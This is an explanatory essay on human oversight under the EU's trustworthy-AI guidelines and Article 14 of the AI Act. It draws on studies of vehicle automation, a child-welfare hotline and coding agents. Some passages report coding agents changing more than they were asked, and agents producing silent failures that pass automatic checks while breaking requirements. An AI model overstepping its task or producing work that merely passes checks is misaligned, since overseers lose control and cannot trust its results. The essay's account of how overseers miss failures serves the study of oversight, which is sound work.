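# Human oversight in the EU's criteria for trustworthy AI: recognising when to take back control of an automated system

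## What the EU criteria ask of the person who oversees the system

In the European Union's policy on artificial intelligence, human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an automated system and correct, override or stop it. Three texts set out what it involves. An expert group presented voluntary ethics guidelines in 2019 and a voluntary checklist in 2020. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes oversight a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but this requirement will not apply before December 2027. Each text relies on an overseer, a person whose job is to watch the system and step in when needed.

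A driver who supervises a car that steers itself is an overseer in this sense. On a motorway, the car keeps to its lane and holds its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel. Suppose that roadworks have shifted the lanes and the car starts to follow the old markings towards a barrier, without any warning. Retaking control then takes four steps, in order. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand that the car is following the wrong line and not making an ordinary small correction, decide to intervene rather than wait, and steer or brake. Even if the brakes work, a driver who fails at any of these steps, for example by not noticing the drift, will not retake control.

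*Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (Fernández Llorca and Gómez, 2021), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to multiple cases in which misuse of Tesla's Autopilot led to fatal accidents. Autopilot steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible for watching the road. The drivers had a steering wheel and brake within reach, so the problem was presumably that they relied on the system and had stopped watching it.

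### The guidelines of 2019 and the assessment list of 2020

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI as an independent body in June 2018. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, including "Respect for Human Autonomy" and "Governance of AI Autonomy" (human oversight). After receiving more than 500 comments, the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. It has seven requirements and combines autonomy and oversight under one heading, "human agency and oversight", which comes first in the summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

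The guidelines rest on four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and the group derives human agency and oversight from the first. Under that principle, people who deal with an AI system should keep their self-determination, and the system should not subordinate, coerce or manipulate them. Oversight therefore entered the EU's criteria largely as a question of who is in charge. Catching faults is a somewhat different aim, because a supervisor who has full authority over a system but never notices when it goes wrong is formally in charge and yet does nothing to prevent harm.

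The guidelines name three forms that oversight can take, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, which came out on 17 July 2020, defines them:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. A caseworker who must approve each decision that a program proposes would be an example.
- Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the design of the system and monitors it in operation, as an operator does in front of a control-room display.
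- Human-in-command means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. This includes deciding not to use it at all, or making sure that somebody can override its decisions.

The definitions describe what a person is able to do, but do not specify how often that person will do it when the occasion arises. The forms of oversight also differ in how much the person has to notice. The caseworker has a reason to look at each proposal, because nothing happens without an approval, and the difficulty is recognising a bad proposal among many good ones. The control-room operator has no such prompt, because the process continues whether or not anyone is paying attention.

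The assessment list turns the guidelines into questions that an organisation answers about itself. The group tested an earlier version in the second half of 2019, partly through fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It recommends that a mixed team of, for instance, designers, lawyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system fill in the final version. Passing the assessment does not guarantee that a system is trustworthy.

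On oversight, the list first asks the organisation to determine which of the three forms applies and whether the system is self-learning or autonomous. It then asks whether the overseers have had specific training in how to exercise oversight, whether the organisation has set up "detection and response mechanisms" for undesirable adverse effects, whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and whether any special controls reflect the system's self-learning or autonomous nature. Of the four steps of retaking control, the stop button serves only the last, acting. The question about detection comes closest to covering the step of noticing, but it does not specify who or what should detect the effects. An automatic alarm would count, and arguably so would a complaints line for the people affected or an employee at a screen. An organisation could answer yes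 to all these questions without having measured how often its overseers spot a fault.

The list includes questions about whether the system could lead end-users to over-rely on it and whether the organisation has procedures to avoid this. These questions are in the subsection on human agency and autonomy, alongside questions about emotional attachment and manipulation, rather than in the subsection on oversight. This is odd, because over-reliance is one of the main reasons an overseer might fail to oversee the system.

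### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and, short of a ban, places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. If a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the hospital is the deployer and the company that built the program is the provider.

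The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, sets out the article in five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 defines the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This puts less emphasis on human autonomy and more on harm than the guidelines do, which makes it more important that the overseer notices problems. Paragraph 3 makes the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

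Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, and they correspond fairly well to the steps of retaking control.

| Point | What the system must enable the overseer to do | Step it serves | Does it presuppose a problem that the overseer has noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | Noticing, with some understanding | No; it asks for the noticing itself |
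| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much | Noticing and deciding | No; it concerns a reason why people fail to notice |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, with the help of available tools and methods | Understanding | Not necessarily; correct interpretation may be how the problem comes to light |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Deciding | Yes, unless the person decides against the system beforehand |
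| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Acting | Yes |

Points (d) and (e) contain the powers people usually mean by human control, but the overseer needs a reason to use them. A doctor may decide in advance, before any fault has occurred, not to use a diagnostic program on children because its documentation covers only adults. In nearly every other case, the overseer overrides a particular output because it looks wrong, or stops the system because it is behaving strangely. The paragraph therefore depends mainly on point (a), the only one that mentions detection.

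Point (b) is unusual for a statute because it names a psychological tendency, automation bias. This means relying too much on a system's output, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system does not report. The drafters were plainly aware that putting a person next to a machine does not ensure effective oversight. But they require only that the overseer can remain aware of the tendency, and someone who understands automation bias well may still approve a wrong recommendation when busy.

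Paragraph 4 requires the system to be provided to the deployer in such a way that the people in charge of oversight "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do what the five points describe. It does not require the overseer to notice anything. One can read this as a duty to supply means, such as information, a readable display and a stop function. Paragraph 1 suggests a stronger reading, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and oversight that regularly misses failures is hard to call effective. The article doesn't specify how many failures an overseer should catch, or how fast, so it leaves open how anyone could test compliance.

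Paragraph 5 takes a different approach to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Every match triggers this check, so nobody has to become suspicious first. However, both people may still confirm a match that is plausible but false. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a wide exception, since a good part of such identification probably takes place in these fields.

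Article 14 mostly addresses design, while Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent people. The commentary site agentliability-eu.pages.dev reads this as an obligation to have named persons with documented competence, authority and a route for escalating problems. They need authority for the third step, deciding. A junior employee may notice and understand that a ranking of job applicants is absurd, but cannot decide to set it aside if that requires a manager's permission.

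### The criteria applied to vehicles

Fernández Llorca and Gómez made what was, to their knowledge, the first attempt to translate the seven requirements to automated driving. They went through the assessment list criterion by criterion, starting from the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Motor vehicles have their own EU approval rules, known as type-approval, and the two offered their report as a contribution to complementary rules for that sector.

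The levels run from 0 to 5 and depend on how the system and the human divide three tasks: controlling the vehicle's motion, watching the road and responding to events on it, and providing the fallback when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Fernández Llorca and Gómez assign each level a role for the human, a share of responsibility, and a form of oversight.

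| Level | What the system does | Role of the human | Responsibility of the human | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings at most | Driver | Full | Human driver |
| 1–2 | Steers or controls speed (Level 1), or does both (Level 2) | Assisted driver | Full | Human-in-the-loop |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions and can issue a request to intervene | Backup driver | Shared | Human-on-the-loop |
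| 4–5 | Drives and provides its own fallback, under set conditions (Level 4) or anywhere (Level 5) | Passenger | None | Human-out-of-the-loop |

The motorway driver following the old lane markings is at Level 2 and has to watch the road the whole time. Fernández Llorca and Gómez would allow no distraction at this level.

The definition of Level 3 allows the backup driver to work or relax while the system drives, as long as he or she responds to a request to intervene, the system's signal to take over. Under the standard, the backup driver must also respond in time to relevant failures in other vehicle systems. Fernández Llorca and Gómez conclude that in practice the driver must watch the road closely enough to take over promptly "without waiting for an explicit intervention request", and that attention must be "almost permanent". They call Level 3 confusing, a transitional step that is perhaps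 necessary but not desirable. They also find it unclear what should happen if the driver does not respond.

This conclusion is drawn from the wording of the standard, and no experiment supports it. It is still persuasive, because a driver who must respond in time but may be warned late, or not at all, has to pay attention almost constantly. The report is less consistent about responsibility. In its table, the human and the system share responsibility at Level 3, but its argument for near-permanent attention relies on the user being "ultimately responsible for any kind of failure". If the driver were only partly responsible, the legal case for constant attention would be weaker, but the physical need to react in time would hardly change.

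Fernández Llorca and Gómez answer the other questions on the assessment list with measures for both the car and the driver. They want the vehicle to monitor the driver for three sorts of distraction (hands off the wheel, eyes off the road and mind off the driving) and to stop automated driving when the driver isn't paying enough attention. They want the driver to understand what state the system is in without being given too much information. On training, they point to aviation, where pilots are trained extensively on automation, and suggest minimum standards for drivers, though probably less demanding ones. They also report that people feel less in control as automation increases, and that a driver who has disengaged in this way can have serious trouble resuming manual control.

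The vehicle report uses the same labels as the guidelines but defines them differently, which can easily confuse someone reading both. Its definitions come from research on human-machine interaction. In the report, "in the loop" means that the system carries out some tasks for a time and then waits for human commands before it continues, while the operator stays permanently connected. The assessment list uses the term to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. "On the loop" in the vehicle report means that the system can complete tasks independently while a human supervises and can intervene if it fails. Read literally, the assessment list has the human on the loop intervene during the design phase and only monitor during operation. The vehicle report also has a category, "out of the loop", that the list lacks, and it has no "in command" category. A passenger in a Level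 4 car who chooses the destination and can request a stop is out of the loop according to the report's table, but might well count as in command under the list.

Even by the report's own definitions, a Level 2 car fits "in the loop" only loosely, because it keeps steering until the driver interrupts it instead of pausing for commands. The driver's work looks a lot like the supervision that the report calls "on the loop". If we know only that a system is said to have a human in the loop, we can tell little about whether that person has to discover failures without help.

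Yet that difference matters most. Detecting a problem unaided is a different job from responding to a request to take over. When the car follows the old lane markings and gives no signal, only the driver can detect the failure. The driver must keep watching through long stretches in which nothing happens, and must tell a real fault from the system's normal behaviour. With a request to intervene, the driver only has to notice an alarm or a vibration, but must still understand the situation, decide what to do and act, possibly within seconds and after being absorbed in an email. The system can only issue requests for failures it can detect in itself, so a backup driver who gets used to prompt and accurate requests is still the only safeguard against the failures it cannot detect. Article 14 covers both jobs but does not distinguish between them. Paragraph 3 allows a provider to build in a signal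 that calls for help, but none of the five points in paragraph 4 requires one.

### The position in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

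The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for comment on 19 May 2026, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. High-risk systems must have human oversight, but under the draft, having a human make the final decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose and area of use, which human involvement cannot change. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays at the same risk level even if a manager signs off on the final hire.

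This is consistent with the doubts that point (b) of Article 14 implies. Letting a signature exempt a system from the strict rules would mean assuming that the signatory catches its errors. Under the draft, the provider has to make oversight possible.

There is still little official guidance on how to do that. The Commission does not appear to have issued any on Article 14, but Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline devoted to the article. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Certain deployers of Annex III systems must complete this assessment before they use a system, a duty that also starts on 2 December 2027.

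Harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request, are to supply most of the technical detail. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as helping providers demonstrate compliance. One standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a provider runs its organisation and does not deal specifically with oversight.

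The standard on human oversight is a draft, numbered prEN 18229-3. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry open until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector. It may be difficult for a standard that covers both exam scoring and surgical robots to specify how quickly a particular overseer should notice a particular fault. No harmonised version seems to have appeared by early December.

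The first edition of prEN 18229-3 may come without much further debate. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If the committee uses this measure for prEN 18229-3, an objection that the draft expects too much or too little of overseers would not change the first edition that providers apply. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

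## The case that a prepared person can recognise when to step in

People who defend the assumption behind Article 14 usually claim only that a person with the right powers, information, state of mind and motives can notice a machine's failures often enough to reduce harm, and that an organisation can create those conditions. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They accept that experiments have often shown people supervising AI badly, but reply that nobody can argue productively about effective oversight without first saying what makes it effective, and that dismissing oversight before then would "throw out the baby with the bathwater".

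They also report that many people want a human involved because a person may judge individual or unusual cases better than a system does, and may be better at considering ethics and social norms.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, like paragraph 2 of Article 14, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They identify four conditions for a person to do that reliably. There must be an action that would avert the harm (causal power), and the person must know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it (epistemic access). The person must also be able to carry out that action (self-control) and want to do so (fitting intentions). An overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

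In a hypothetical case, a program decides claims for housing support, and a benefits officer reviews its refusals before the letters go out. One claimant's employer has just paid three months of overdue wages at once. The program counts the whole sum as one month's income, which puts the claimant over the limit, and refuses the claim.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The officer has it if they can hold back the letter or reverse the refusal. A "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection form that nobody reads, does not count. Causal power helps the officer notice errors only indirectly. Someone whose objections never change anything has little reason to look for errors, and someone who can slow the queue down or call up more documents will see more.

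Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well, and it bears most directly on noticing. The officer has to know that the money was back pay, that the rules spread back pay over the months it covers, and how to reverse a refusal. A screen that reads "income above limit" provides none of this. The program's arithmetic is correct, but the error is in its input. This fits Sterz and colleagues' criticism of the AI Act that paragraph 4 requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but does not mention its input.

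Self-control means that the officer can choose any available course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. On the hundredth file of the day, the officer may have the payslip open and not take it in. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person cannot help drifting off. They conclude that oversight would then be ineffective, so their account allows that there are some jobs even a conscientious person cannot do.

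Fitting intentions mean that the officer wants to prevent wrongful refusals while giving due weight to other interests. These intentions determine whether the officer looks for mistakes. An officer whose manager counts closed files has a reason not to open the payslip. Accountability may make officers more careful if they have to justify their decisions, but it may also persuade them to let a bad refusal stand if they have to write a report after every override.

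An officer who meets all four conditions will catch the error, but this is partly true by definition. Epistemic access includes knowing that a risk is imminent, so anyone who has it has already noticed the problem. The definition cannot establish how often a trained officer in a real office would have this access, which is the question that matters for the EU texts. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge vague, and say that working out which measures support which condition will in some cases take considerable empirical research.

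The measures they suggest are at least specific. Training can show overseers system errors before they meet any on the job. A tool can flag doubtful outputs so that overseers have fewer to read. The officer can also form a view of the claim before seeing the program's decision, because a person who has seen the answer tends to pick out the facts that agree with it.

### From available cues to a judgement

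*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) later divided epistemic access into stages at which it can fail. Its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. The test of effectiveness is "the reduced likelihood of occurrence and severity of harms". By this standard, the benefits office has effective oversight if fewer wrongful refusals reach claimants, regardless of how many stop buttons it has.

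Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Synergy is the most demanding, because the person must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, ideally so that human and machine together do better than either would separately. An officer who reversed every refusal would catch all the wrongful ones but fail at synergy, because the officer would also reverse the correct ones.

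The framework treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers must tell signs of trouble from the normal background. They gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. A cue must first be available, and then the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. In the benefits case, the cue is the word "arrears" on a payslip. If the payslip is in another department's database, the cue is not available. If it is on the fourth page of a scanned attachment, the officer may not detect it. An officer who does see it may take "arrears" to mean that the claimant owes money. The claimant gets the same wrongful letter each time, but the first failure calls for access to the database, the second for a better screen layout, and the third for training and feedback on past cases.

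An overseer who correctly judges that something is wrong also needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. The intervention has to be feasible with the time and resources that the situation allows.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers, so the front-line officer does not have to catch everything. Real-time oversight covers individual outputs, systemic oversight covers the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. An officer may take one odd refusal for bad luck, but an analyst reviewing a month of refusals could see that dozens involve back pay.

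Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers. This documentation exercise showed that the template helps people think about an oversight arrangement, but it did not measure whether overseers then caught more errors.

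### An overseer need not take part in every decision

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, answer one objection to Article 14, that nobody can examine every output of a fast system. They argue that an overseer doesn't have to. They distinguish two positions a person can hold while a system is running. A "gate" is a person whose contribution the process needs to produce a decision. A "switch" is a person who can prevent or change a decision that would otherwise take effect. For example, an officer is a gate if no refusal letter can leave the office without the officer's signature, and a switch if the letters go out on Friday unless the officer pulls one. Baum and Laux call these positions human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, defining both terms more narrowly than the EU guidelines do.

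They argue that oversight lies in the ability to switch from monitoring to intervening. They describe an overseer as someone who is "systematically prepared" to monitor operations consciously and intervene if necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially. An officer who signs every letter without reading it is not overseeing the program, even if no letter can go out without that signature. An officer who signs nothing can oversee it by knowing which refusals tend to go wrong and watching for them. This is still oversight in a week when every letter is correct, because the officer would have stopped a faulty one.

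Baum and Laux use this to compare Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". As Article 22 is worded, a perfunctory signature could be enough to avoid the restriction, because the test is whether a human had a part in the decision. Article 14's test is whether the human was effective, so it might protect people better while requiring fewer signatures.

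The distinction does not fit the Act perfectly, since the two people who confirm a biometric match under Article 14(5) are both gates. Baum and Laux say they are not interpreting the Act's terms. They allow one person to hold both roles, but warn that running a process can make someone lose the critical distance needed to oversee it.

They also acknowledge two ways in which their overseer might fail to notice problems. Someone waiting to take back control must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. Long experience with a system can also make an overseer's judgement less independent. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician now assesses danger the way the system does, and may therefore miss what it misses.

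Kevin Baum is an author of all three works, and Markus Langer and Johann Laux are each an author of two. The works are successive versions of one argument, and none of them reports how often overseers catch errors.

### Hotline staff who overrode wrong scores

The best-known field evidence comes from a software fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. The score, calculated from administrative records, estimated how likely the children were to be placed outside the home or reported again. When the estimated risk of placement was in the top bands, the tool marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's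 approval to decline it.

It later emerged that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown wrong scores for some reports, though most of the errors were small. The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did. Their data, from January 2015 to December 2017, covered 11,802 reports on which staff were free to decide.

Staff did well with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Reports that should have been marked mandatory were about as likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile, since social workers who visited families in the same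 band opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the others.

Scores that were too high had a weaker effect. Staff investigated 66% of the reports the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Outside the top band, they hardly seemed to react to overestimates. Perhaps they thought a needless visit was less harmful than missing a necessary one.

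Staff changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory mark, and afterwards they investigated 71%. It is less certain that they recognised the wrong scores as wrong, because someone who heard an alarming call and gave the score only moderate weight would have made much the same decisions. The result is equally good for the child either way, but the difference matters for the EU criteria. Point (a) of paragraph 4 concerns detecting malfunctions, and the staff seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the broken queries. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs.

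### Developers who interrupt AI agents

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a developer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise the company's own agent, Claude Code. As users gained experience, they moved from being what Baum and Laux call gates to being switches. The share of sessions in which they let the agent act without any approvals rose from roughly 20% to over 40%, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work by the agent, and more experienced users did so in around 9%.

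This fits the case for a prepared overseer, though other explanations are possible. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings steer newcomers towards approving each step. Not every interruption was a response to an error. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that rules should not require people to approve every action.

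Independent data show even more intervention. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about as rarely as newcomers in Anthropic's data, but after roughly 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They did this about as often when the agent wrote practically all of the code, so they hadn't become passive. But they were mostly judging finished work, which is easier than catching a failure in progress.

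In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, who reported intervening when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a qualitative study, adds that oversight starts before the agent begins work. Developers revise its plan and steer it away from pitfalls they foresee, so they already have an idea of where things might go wrong.

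Knowing the subject also appears to help. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Among the sessions that ran into trouble, 4% ended in verified success when the user was a novice at the task, compared with 15% when the user was an expert. However, the expertise rating depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so some of this link is built into the measure.

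### What the successes share and what they leave open

In both settings, people had information that the system lacked. Hotline staff had the call itself and could look up the correct values in the records when a score was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined after the launch would do as well, but could not tell from their data. A developer knows what the software is supposed to do, while the agent has to infer it from instructions. The benefits officer has a similar advantage only when the payslip is available as well as the program's summary.

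Staff also had the authority to disagree with the tool. They declined about a third of the investigations it marked as mandatory, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. A developer can stop an agent at any moment.

Feedback is plentiful in software, where a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not carry over to fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. At the hotline, a visit could show whether a worry was justified, but no visit followed when staff declined a report, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not say how much staff learned about outcomes. The benefits officer may get even less feedback, because the office does not learn of a wrongful refusal if the claimant accepts it.

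The usage data have a larger gap, because they count the times people stepped in but not the failures people let through. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code changes written almost entirely by agents, against 0.12 in those written by humans, even though users pushed back at similar rates. People can also be careful about some things and not others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

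Researchers have to plant errors to learn what people miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions contained a silent failure, meaning one that the system does not signal. The code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They corrected 28 of the 71 silent failures. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

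The results from Dissanayake and colleagues support the claim that skill and feedback help people notice silent failures. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of these failures, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so even the advanced group missed about four in ten. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The overall rate rose from 28% to 51% after participants had seen their results from a first round. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect.

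The hotline staff decided every case themselves, with the call fresh in their minds, so their record is weak evidence about an overseer who only watches and may go weeks without intervening. The developers who let their agents run were closer to that role, but they found something to object to after nearly half of the prompts. If the benefits program were wrong only once in a thousand refusals, the officer would have far less reason to keep opening payslips.

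## The case that a person watching reliable automation will miss its failures

Since the early 1980s, researchers who study how people work with machines have argued that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and get worse at it as the machine improves. In their view, even a careful and willing overseer would miss failures, because automation takes away much of what a person needs to notice them.

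### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known statement of the case is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London. She was writing mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, and by an irony she meant a result that is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Put in order, her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers install automatic control because it can do the job better than the operator, whom they may regard as unreliable and inefficient.
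2. They cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. This may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may give little thought to supporting it.
3. The operator also has to monitor the automatic control and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.
4. People cannot watch for rare faults for long. Bainbridge took from experiments on vigilance that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
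5. The operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it decides faster, considers more factors and applies more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose view should win when the two disagree.
6. Meanwhile, the operator's skill and knowledge fade for lack of practice, and someone who is not running the process has no up-to-date picture of its state.
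7. When the operator does have to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the work demands more skill than usual.

She concludes that automation gives the operator a task that only a person already controlling the process could do.

Operators need time to build an up-to-date picture of what a process is doing. In manually run plants, they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm in an automated plant does not have that time and must act on very little information.

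Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipe is slowly clogging. The controller opens the valve a little further each hour, and the temperature stays where it should be. An operator who watches the temperature sees a healthy process until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements like these, and to "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse.

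Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators don't get the practice that frequent alarms provide. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. The Allegheny County hotline staff who overrode wrong risk scores had also learned their work before the scores were introduced.

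Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that most systems work only because people adapt to conditions that the designers failed to foresee. They cite anaesthetic teams who rearranged a new monitoring display before each procedure so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The fact that people miss failures therefore does not show that they are the weak component and that designers should remove them. But the anaesthetic teams needed the display for their own work and discovered its shortcomings by using it, whereas a person who only watches has fewer chances to discover them.

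### Endsley and the out-of-the-loop problem

According to Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, a person watching automation loses situation awareness, which she divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the task, and anticipating what comes next. On the motorway with the shifted lanes, a driver at the first level sees two sets of markings. At the second, the driver understands that the car is following the old set, and at the third, the driver foresees that it will reach the barrier in a few seconds. A driver who reaches only the first level will brake too late, despite having seen everything necessary.

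People who oversee automation tend to fall "out of the loop", a phrase that describes a state of mind here but a passenger's role in Fernández Llorca and Gómez. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), produced by Endsley's office, the US Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, says that such people are slow to detect a problem and then slow to work out what it is. It gives three causes: displays may provide too little information about what the system is doing, vigilance declines, and people take in information passively when they no longer have to act on it.

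The evidence for the third cause includes a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that the shift from active to passive processing most likely caused the low awareness. The level of control people kept also mattered, which suggests that designers can reduce the problem by leaving people some decisions to make.

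Endsley later generalised this as the automation conundrum in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its overseers become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. The claim covers automation that handles more functions, runs for longer or carries out longer sequences of tasks.

More reliable automation can be more dangerous if the person watching it becomes less attentive. In an invented example, a car needs the driver's correction once every 100 kilometres, and the driver, who has learned to expect this, misses 5% of these moments. Over 100,000 kilometres, that makes 1,000 failures and 50 misses. A software update then cuts the failures to 200, but the driver relaxes and misses half of them, or 100. The car is now five times as reliable, but if all misses are equally dangerous, driving it is twice as risky. If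 a second update cut the failures to two, even a driver who missed both would be much safer than at the start.

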